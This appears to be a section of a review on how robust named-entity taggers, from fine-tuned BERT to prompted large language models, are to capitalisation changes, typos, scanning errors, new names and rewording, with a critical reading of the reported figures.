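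García-Pablos, Mandravickaitė and Veršinskienė (2023), in *On Checking Robustness on Named Entity Recognition with Pre-trained Transformers Models*, compared CANINE, which reads single characters, with multilingual BERT and mDeBERTa, which use word pieces. They changed a word's capitalisation with a probability of 10 per cent and its letters with a probability of 5 per cent. The table shows F1 on the original text and the points lost when they made both kinds of change.

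| Data set | CANINE | Multilingual BERT | mDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| English CoNLL-2003 | 90.1 (−2.3) | 90.7 (−5.2) | 88.3 (−5.0) |
| Spanish CoNLL-2002 | 85.7 (−2.2) | 87.1 (−7.0) | 88.2 (−3.6) |
| Dutch CoNLL-2002 | 87.8 (−6.0) | 90.4 (−9.1) | 92.2 (−5.6) |
| English WNUT-17 | 41.3 (−8.1) | 44.1 (−8.9) | 48.3 (−6.7) |

CANINE lost the least on English and Spanish news, and the differences were much larger than the variation of about 0.4 points between training runs. But mDeBERTa lost the least on the other two data sets. It also had the highest F1 on noisy text on every data set except English news, so the most stable model was not always the best choice for noisy text.

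These losses are small partly because García-Pablos and colleagues trained each model on text with the same kind of noise as the test set. The experiment measures how well a model can adapt to noise. A tagger trained on clean text would probably lose more.

Das and Paik tested taggers on text with all capitals removed and on text with capitals added to random words. Both changes caused large losses in every tagger that normally uses capitals, though the losses from random capitals were slightly smaller. BERT was the most robust to missing capitals and Flair to random ones. For text with unreliable capitals, training a tagger on text without capitals worked better than trying to restore the correct capitals before tagging.

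### Whether training on altered text helps

The obvious remedy is to include altered sentences in the training data. Namysl and colleagues did this for scanning errors and recovered between 8 and 11 points on English text, with almost no loss on clean text. The training noise was simpler than the test noise, so a developer does not need to know exactly which errors a scanner will make.

Training on altered text worked less well for difficult names. The best method in *RockNER* replaced the letters of names in the training data with random ones, and raised RoBERTa's F1 on new names only from 63.4 to 66.3. Training with 30 per cent of the boundary words hidden lowered the success rate of the ViBA attack on English OntoNotes from 73.2 to 63.7 per cent, but raised it on the Chinese version from 85.5 to 87.1 per cent.

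How much a tagger appears to benefit from training on typos can depend on the metric. Simoncini and Spanakis trained a BERT tagger on 5,000 sentences and then added 500 with harmful typos. The typo attack's success rate fell only from 89 to 84 per cent, but F1 on the attacked text rose from 51 to 72. An attack on a sample counts as successful whether the tagger gets one entity wrong or all of them, so the success rate does not reflect most of the improvement.

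Srinivasan and Vajjala compared full retraining with a short round of extra training on altered sentences. Both improved F1 on original and altered text. Retraining was significantly better for German and Hindi, but the two methods did not differ significantly for English. The altered sentences came from the test set, with 60 per cent used for training and 40 per cent for testing. If the final test included the originals of the training sentences, some of the gain on original text may come from the models having trained on nearly the same sentences.

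Liu and colleagues' 2026 phishing detector, described earlier, also held up well after such training, but without a version trained only on normal names to compare it with, it is unclear how much the training contributed.

### How far the figures can be compared

The table brings together the main results for NER. An arrow separates the score before the change from the score after it.

| Study | Change | Tagger and data | Score used | Result |
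|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vajjala and Balasubramaniam | Random Thai names | Stanza, OntoNotes | F1, all types | 88.7 → 85.6 |
| Vajjala and Balasubramaniam | Random Thai names | Stanza, OntoNotes | F1, persons only | 93.3 → 80.8 |
| *RockNER* | Names chosen for difficulty | RoBERTa, OntoNotes | F1, all types | 92.4 → 63.4 |
| Srinivasan and Vajjala | Up to three random context words | Flair, CoNLL-2003 | F1, all types | 92 → 85 |
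| Simoncini and Spanakis | Context words found by search | BERT, CoNLL-2003 | Samples with at least one entity wrong | 44% |
| Jin and colleagues | Up to three words found by search | BERT, CoNLL-2003 | Sentences with at least one entity wrong | 54% |
| Yang and colleagues | Inserted part of a name | RoBERTa, English OntoNotes | Sentences with either kind of success | 70% |
| Yang and colleagues | Inserted part of a name | RoBERTa, English OntoNotes | Entities that can change original labels | 17.1% |
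| Namysl and colleagues | Scanning errors | BERT with fixed weights, CoNLL-2003 | F1, all types | 90.9 → 68.2 |
| García-Pablos and colleagues | Capitals and typos, also in training | Multilingual BERT, CoNLL-2003 | F1, all types | 90.7 → 85.5 |

The success rates cannot be compared with the F1 losses. For the same attack, Jin and colleagues report a success rate of 54 per cent and a fall in F1 from 98 to 79. ViBA's 70 per cent also cannot be compared with the other sentence rates, because it includes changes that may not be errors.

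Even the F1 losses don't all measure the same thing. Vajjala and Balasubramaniam drew names at random and changed one entity type at a time, while *RockNER* changed all types and mostly used names that the taggers had already got wrong. The results for scanning errors and for typos with capitals come from taggers that were trained differently. The safest comparisons are within a single study, where the data, score and method stay the same.

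There is less evidence on other labelling tasks. It includes the attack on part-of-speech taggers described earlier and Kamp and colleagues' study of argument recognition, where accuracy fell by up to 0.077 and adding a conditional random field made the drop smaller.

### What makes the taggers unstable

Researchers have proposed that taggers memorise names, rely too much on capitals, or fail when an unfamiliar spelling changes how a word is split into pieces. Many experiments cannot distinguish these causes. For example, a typo in "Munich" makes a memorised name unfamiliar and also changes its word pieces, so the large effect of typos inside names fits both explanations.

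*RockNER* argues that taggers rely on memorisation, because new names did much more harm than new context words. But it replaced every name, mostly with difficult ones, and only some of the context words. When Srinivasan and Vajjala made random changes to English CoNLL-2003, replacing context words lowered scores by about 7 points and shuffling names lowered them by only 3 or 4, so the taggers did use the context.

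The results of the "Dodo" test are also hard to explain if taggers only memorise names. "Dodo" is an uncommon name, yet Stanza's F1 on persons fell by only 0.3 points and spaCy's by 2.0. Spark NLP's fell by 10.1 points, but one word repeated throughout a test set is weak evidence about new names in general. The evidence better fits the weaker claim that taggers can often recognise an unfamiliar name from its context but make more mistakes when the name itself suggests a different type.

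*RockNER* also reports that new names and new context words caused errors on largely different entities. The overlap between the two groups (entities in both divided by entities in either) was only 0.04. The paper interprets this as evidence of two separate weaknesses. However, overlap tends to be low when one group is small. If new names caused errors on 29 per cent of entities and new context words independently caused errors on 5 per cent, the overlap would also be about 0.04. The figure is therefore consistent with unrelated errors, but does not show that the two changes affect different kinds of entity.

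Yang and colleagues propose that taggers especially memorise the first and last words of names. On English OntoNotes, hiding one of these words lowered the probability of the original type by nearly 50 per cent, far more than hiding a middle word did. But hiding the first or last word of a one-word name hides the whole name, and only names of three or more words have a middle. A fairer test would compare the two kinds of word only within those longer names.

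The evidence for reliance on capitals is stronger. Removing capitals removes information, such as the difference between "Turkey" and "turkey", so some loss is unavoidable. Das and Paik therefore used a version of the CoreNLP tagger trained without capitals as a benchmark. The ordinary taggers still had large losses compared with this benchmark, which suggests that lower-case text contains information they do not use.

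Word pieces seem to explain part of the effect of changing capitals. When García-Pablos and colleagues changed only the capitals in English news, CANINE lost 0.6 points and multilingual BERT lost 2.9 from the same changes. A changed capital alters one character for CANINE but can alter several word pieces for BERT. In Dutch, however, mDeBERTa, which also uses word pieces, lost 3.4 points, only slightly more than CANINE's 3.1.

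These models also differ in their pre-training, which could explain some of the gap. A cleaner test would keep the model and the text the same and change only how the words are split into pieces, as Steger and colleagues did for multiple-choice questions. On a tagger, this would show how many labels change because of the split alone.

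## What has been found in large language models used as taggers

Developers can use a large language model as a tagger without training it on labelled sentences by writing a prompt that lists the entity types, describes the answer format and includes the text. Otmakhova and colleagues illustrate their prompt with the text "Ronald will travel to Iceland" and an answer that lists "Ronald" as a person and "Iceland" as a location. The answer leaves the other three words unlabelled, so a program has to match the list to the text before anyone can count flips.

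### Where the instability can come from

A fine-tuned BERT tagger picks one label from a fixed set for every token. A prompted model instead writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the earlier ones, so an early difference can change the rest of the list. The model can also leave out a name, correct its spelling, make up a type or produce an answer that the program cannot read. The intended format can be unclear too. In Otmakhova and colleagues' prompt, the format description puts each type under "label", but the sample answer puts it under "value", so a program that accepted only one would reject correct answers in the other form.

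The prompt also contains much less information about the task than a training set. It names eight types but does not define where a name ends or whether a group of animals such as the Cnidaria counts as one. A fine-tuned tagger learns these conventions from examples, while a prompted model has to guess them, which probably produces more near-ties and therefore more flips.

A large language model's output can change because of the prompt, random sampling or the text. To isolate the effect of the text, an experimenter keeps the prompt fixed and measures how much the output varies when the same input is run repeatedly. Repeating the comparison with several prompts also helps. If typos lower a model's F1 by 5 points with one prompt and 1 point with another, neither figure describes the model in general.

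### Seventeen kinds of change and eight models

Otmakhova and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind, on about 100 Few-NERD sentences for each of 17 changes. They fine-tuned three older language models, BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and prompted five large ones. The table gives U, the average size of the change in a sentence's F1, counting both gains and losses.

| Kind of change | Mean | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.1 | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 |
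|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names from under-represented regions | 25.8 | 22.0 | 27.8 | 22.3 | 26.0 | 27.0 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 29.0 |
| Shorter or longer sentence | 11.8 | 9.7 | 12.6 | 12.7 | 15.7 | 6.4 | 11.8 | 12.2 | 13.1 |
| Capitals | 11.5 | 9.1 | 13.6 | 11.3 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 0.9 | 19.3 | 13.1 |
| Word added with a conjunction | 9.3 | 11.7 | 13.2 | 9.4 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
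| Two entities swapped | 9.3 | 10.8 | 12.4 | 8.3 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| Casual style | 8.8 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 11.8 | 12.2 | 13.1 |
| Singlish | 8.5 | 7.0 | 13.2 | 5.9 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 12.6 | 7.4 | 8.4 |
| Punctuation | 7.8 | 7.8 | 15.0 | 7.1 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Active to passive | 7.7 | 8.3 | 11.3 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 5.7 |
| Negation | 7.4 | 10.5 | 15.2 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
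| Synonym, related word or invented word | 6.5 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Added opinion | 5.4 | 7.1 | 14.0 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Spelling | 5.0 | 7.3 | 11.4 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Old-fashioned word | 4.8 | 7.7 | 10.6 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Word with a prefix or suffix | 4.6 | 9.5 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
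| Compound word | 4.3 | 7.0 | 12.9 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| Linking word added, changed or removed | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| Mean | 8.4 | 9.3 | 13.0 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 8.3 |

New names had by far the largest effect, with a U between 22 and 29 for every model. An earlier version of the paper, which covered six of the models, reports whether F1 rose or fell. It multiplies the change in F1 by a factor that gives slightly more weight to accurate models. By that measure, new names raised F1 by 0.7 to 7.3 points for five models and lowered it by 4.1 points for Claude. Only BERT's 7.3-point rise was statistically significant.

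Some of this effect may come from the labels. The original sentences have Few-NERD's own labels, but the sentences with new names were labelled by online annotators, who often disagreed. If the annotators marked name boundaries differently, F1 would change even for a perfectly stable model. This would also help explain why eight very different models score so similarly on this test.

Negation had little effect on NER, with an average U of 7.4, compared with 19.1 for sentiment, 24.4 for pronoun reference and 30.0 for contradictions in dialogue. This is unsurprising because adding "not" to a sentence doesn't change its names. Spelling changes also had a small effect, but most sentences had only one such change, which may not have been in a name. The scanning errors that caused large losses in fine-tuned taggers involved much more noise.

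Whether the large models rely less on capitals than GPT-2 and T5 depends on the score. In the paper's earlier version, GPT-2 lost 16.9 F1 points and T5 lost 10.7, while GPT-4o lost only 0.5, Claude 3.8 and Llama 6.4. By that measure, the large models rely less on capitals. But GPT-4o's U for capitals is 11.3, close to T5's 13.1. If both versions of the paper scored the same outputs, GPT-4o's losses averaged about 6 points and its gains about 5, while nearly all of GPT-2's changes were losses. GPT-4o's answers therefore changed often, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out in its overall F1.

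Punctuation changes lowered Claude's score by 6.7 points and Llama's by 5.7, compared with 4.5 for BERT. Some of these changes removed the space between two words, and the models often missed names joined in this way, such as "DivineStyler". In Singlish sentences, a model labelled the particle "lah" as an organisation.

The results for capitals and punctuation are more convincing than the isolated effects elsewhere in the earlier version, because they recur across models. That version makes about 100 comparisons for NER, so about five would be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. GPT-4o, for instance, improved significantly when a conjunction was added (4.3 points) and when a word was replaced (3.6 points). Otmakhova and colleagues suggest that names stand out more when GPT-4o itself has rewritten the words around them. This possibility is a good reason not to test a model on sentences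 it has altered, but chance could also explain two gains of this size.

### Figures that look wrong

BERT's U of 0.9 for capitals is implausibly low. The paper lists the model as cased BERT, which distinguishes capitals from small letters. The uncased version converts all text to lower case first, so changing capitals would have almost no effect on it. BERT also scores exactly 0 on this test for sentiment and dialogue. In the earlier version of the paper, BERT lost 12.3 points on NER when the capitals changed. A U of 0.9 means that almost no sentence's score changed, so the two NER figures cannot come from the same outputs.

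The most likely explanation is that the later NER experiment used the uncased model by mistake. The paper does not explain the figure, but BERT's score of 15.2 for capitals on pronoun reference suggests that not every task used the same version. If BERT's true score for capitals on NER was about 12, its mean U would be 8.1 instead of 7.4.

BERT, GPT-2 and T5 also each have the same scores and confidence intervals for sentence length as for casual style, and the paper doesn't explain why. The earlier version reports different effects for these two tests (for T5, a rise of 0.6 points for length and a fall of 7.0 for style), so one row is probably a copy of the other. Llama's scores are also the same in both rows, but its intervals differ by 0.1 at each end. The duplicated values are closer to the other models' results for length, which suggests that the style figures are wrong. If the three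 fine-tuned models actually scored about 5 for style, their means would fall by 0.4 to 0.5 points.

### Are reasoning models as unstable as fine-tuned taggers?

GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They have the highest mean U in the table, so they appear to be at least as unstable on NER as the fine-tuned taggers.

The comparison is not fair, though, because both reasoning models ran at temperature 1, their default, while the other three large models ran at 0. Otmakhova and colleagues report no repeated runs, so U includes an unknown and possibly large amount of variation from sampling. For example, if a model labels all three names in a sentence correctly in four runs out of five and gives one of them the wrong type in the fifth, the sentence's F1 is either 1 or 0.67. Two independent runs then differ 32 per cent of the time,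 which gives an expected U of about 11 even if the text never changes.

The pattern in the table fits this explanation. GPT-5's lowest U for any kind of change is 6.3 and DeepSeek R1's is 8.2, while each of the other six models has a U of 2.2 or less for at least one kind. Replacing a word with a compound should hardly affect the names in a sentence, yet it gives DeepSeek R1 a U of 12.9, compared with 1.0 for Llama. The new names affected every model strongly, and on these the two reasoning models score about the same as the rest.

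Some evidence suggests that sampling is not the main cause. On maths problems, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 had a mean U of only 1.6 and 2.0 at the same temperature. But these results may not apply to NER, because different chains of reasoning can reach the one correct answer to a maths problem, while a list of names can vary in many small ways. Running the original NER sentences a second time would show how much of the instability comes from sampling.

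Another experiment in the same paper suggests that these scores may change easily. Otmakhova and colleagues added a line to GPT-5's prompt that described the change made to the text. U for NER fell by an average of 1.9 points across the 17 tests, falling in 12 and rising by at most 1.0 points in the other five. The largest fall, 5.2 points, was for words with a prefix or suffix, although knowing that one ordinary word has changed in this way should hardly help a model find names. The fall may therefore come from random variation between runs, or from adding any line at all to the prompt.

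Unreadable answers could also raise U. The reasoning models had a limit of 4,096 output tokens, and if this included the reasoning, a long chain of reasoning could have cut off the final list. One sentence whose F1 falls from 1 to 0 adds one point to the average over 100 sentences.

The published confidence intervals are too wide to settle the comparison. They run from 4.1 to 11.4 for BERT's mean of 7.4 and from 8.6 to 17.9 for DeepSeek R1's mean of 13.0. Their ends are averages of the ends of the 17 tests' separate intervals, which would be right only if the errors in all 17 tests rose and fell together. If the tests were independent, the intervals would be about a quarter as wide, roughly 6.5 to 8.3 for BERT and 11.9 to 14.1 for DeepSeek R1. The true widths are probably in between, because many of the tests are likely to use the same original sentences.

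DeepSeek R1 scored higher than BERT in 16 of the 17 tests, so the choice of sentences probably doesn't explain its higher U, which could come from either the altered text or sampling. The evidence for GPT-5 is weaker, because its mean is 1.9 points above BERT's, but only 1.2 above if BERT's true score for capitals was about 12. The remaining models are too close together to rank confidently.

Otmakhova and colleagues also conclude that, across all their tasks, reasoning models are more robust than the other large models. However, their all-task averages leave out NER for 8 of the 13 kinds of change. For example, GPT-5's average of 1.7 for capitals is the mean of its scores for dialogue (4.2), sentiment (0.0) and maths (1.0), without its 9.1 for NER. The cause may be that the task tables use different names for the same category, such as "Orthography" and "Orthographic". If all six tasks are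 weighted equally, the average is about 6.6 for GPT-5, between 7.1 and 7.8 for Claude, Llama and GPT-4o, and 8.4 for DeepSeek R1. The two reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, are then the most and least stable of the five, respectively.

The paper reports changes in F1 rather than F1 itself, so readers cannot tell from these scores which model finds the most names in altered text.

### Scanning errors, spelling mistakes and rewording

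Tests with real scanning errors have produced mixed results. *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (2025) tests how well GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash extract people's names, occupations and addresses from historical directories. The models worked from a correct transcription, from a scanner's faulty text and directly from page images. With the faulty text, Gemini recognised first names and surnames about as well as before, but did significantly worse on occupations and addresses. GPT-4o's results fell more evenly across the kinds of detail.

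The paper concludes that scanning errors do not substantially reduce performance. This holds for Gemini on names, but not for all the other results. Directory entries tend to follow a regular order, which can help a model identify a misspelt surname, so the results may not apply to news articles. Some errors were unrelated to misread letters. For example, the models could fail to recognise a short line such as "nr 4" as a sub-heading that gives the house number for all the entries below it.

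*Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi, 2025) tested nine models on real spelling mistakes collected from Wikipedia's edit history in six languages. The models had between 0.2 and 13 billion parameters, and the tasks were NER and two classification tasks. The average loss was between 2.3 and 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest version of mT5, a multilingual relative of T5, was the most robust on average, and mT5 models generally did better than BLOOM, Falcon and BERT-like models. These averages combine all three tasks, so the loss on NER alone could be larger or smaller.

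Results from other tasks are a poor guide to how these changes affect tagging. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tests 41 models on identifying what a user wants from a short request. Among the 28 models that were reasonably accurate on clean text, lowercasing the text made no measurable difference, and typos did the most harm. In NER, by contrast, changing capitals affected most models in the table above more than changing spelling did, possibly because a name can be harder to recognise in lower case, while a request to set an alarm is just as clear.

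The most accurate model on clean text can be among the more fragile. In the same study, Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on the original requests (0.718), but typos lowered its accuracy by nearly nine times as many percentage points as they lowered Qwen2.5-7B's. The ratio is uncertain because it comes from one random set of typos in 500 requests. The effect of typos also varies with the task. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports larger losses on maths problems than on judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the performance of Qwen models hardly changed at a typo rate of 10 per cent.

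There is less evidence on rewording. *Preserving Knowledge Invariance* introduces a benchmark for open information extraction, in which a model lists the facts in a sentence without a fixed set of types. The benchmark groups sentences that express the same facts in different words and sentence structures, and counts a model as robust only if it is consistently accurate across a group. This is stricter than comparing one original with one altered version. It would suit prompted taggers, because an average over rewordings can hide a single rewording that makes the model miss a name.

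### Newer models

The newest language model in these tagging tests, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so all of them are older than the models in general use in late 2026. Similar tests of newer models may exist, but none is well known. *Brittlebench* includes a slightly newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and reports that typos and spacing changes reduced its accuracy about as much as they did for models with public weights. Adding padding to the prompt did it little harm. But these results come from general benchmarks, and applying them to tagging can be misleading, as the difference between NER and intent classification shows.

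Larger models are not necessarily more stable. Otmakhova and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama, but only on maths problems. Mean U was 10.8 for the model with 8 billion parameters, 4.2 for the one with 70 billion, and 5.5 for the one with 405 billion.

The altered Few-NERD sentences and their labels are public, so other researchers can run the NER test on a current model without paying for new annotation. However, a newer model may have been trained on some of the original sentences, and could do better on those than on the altered versions for that reason alone.
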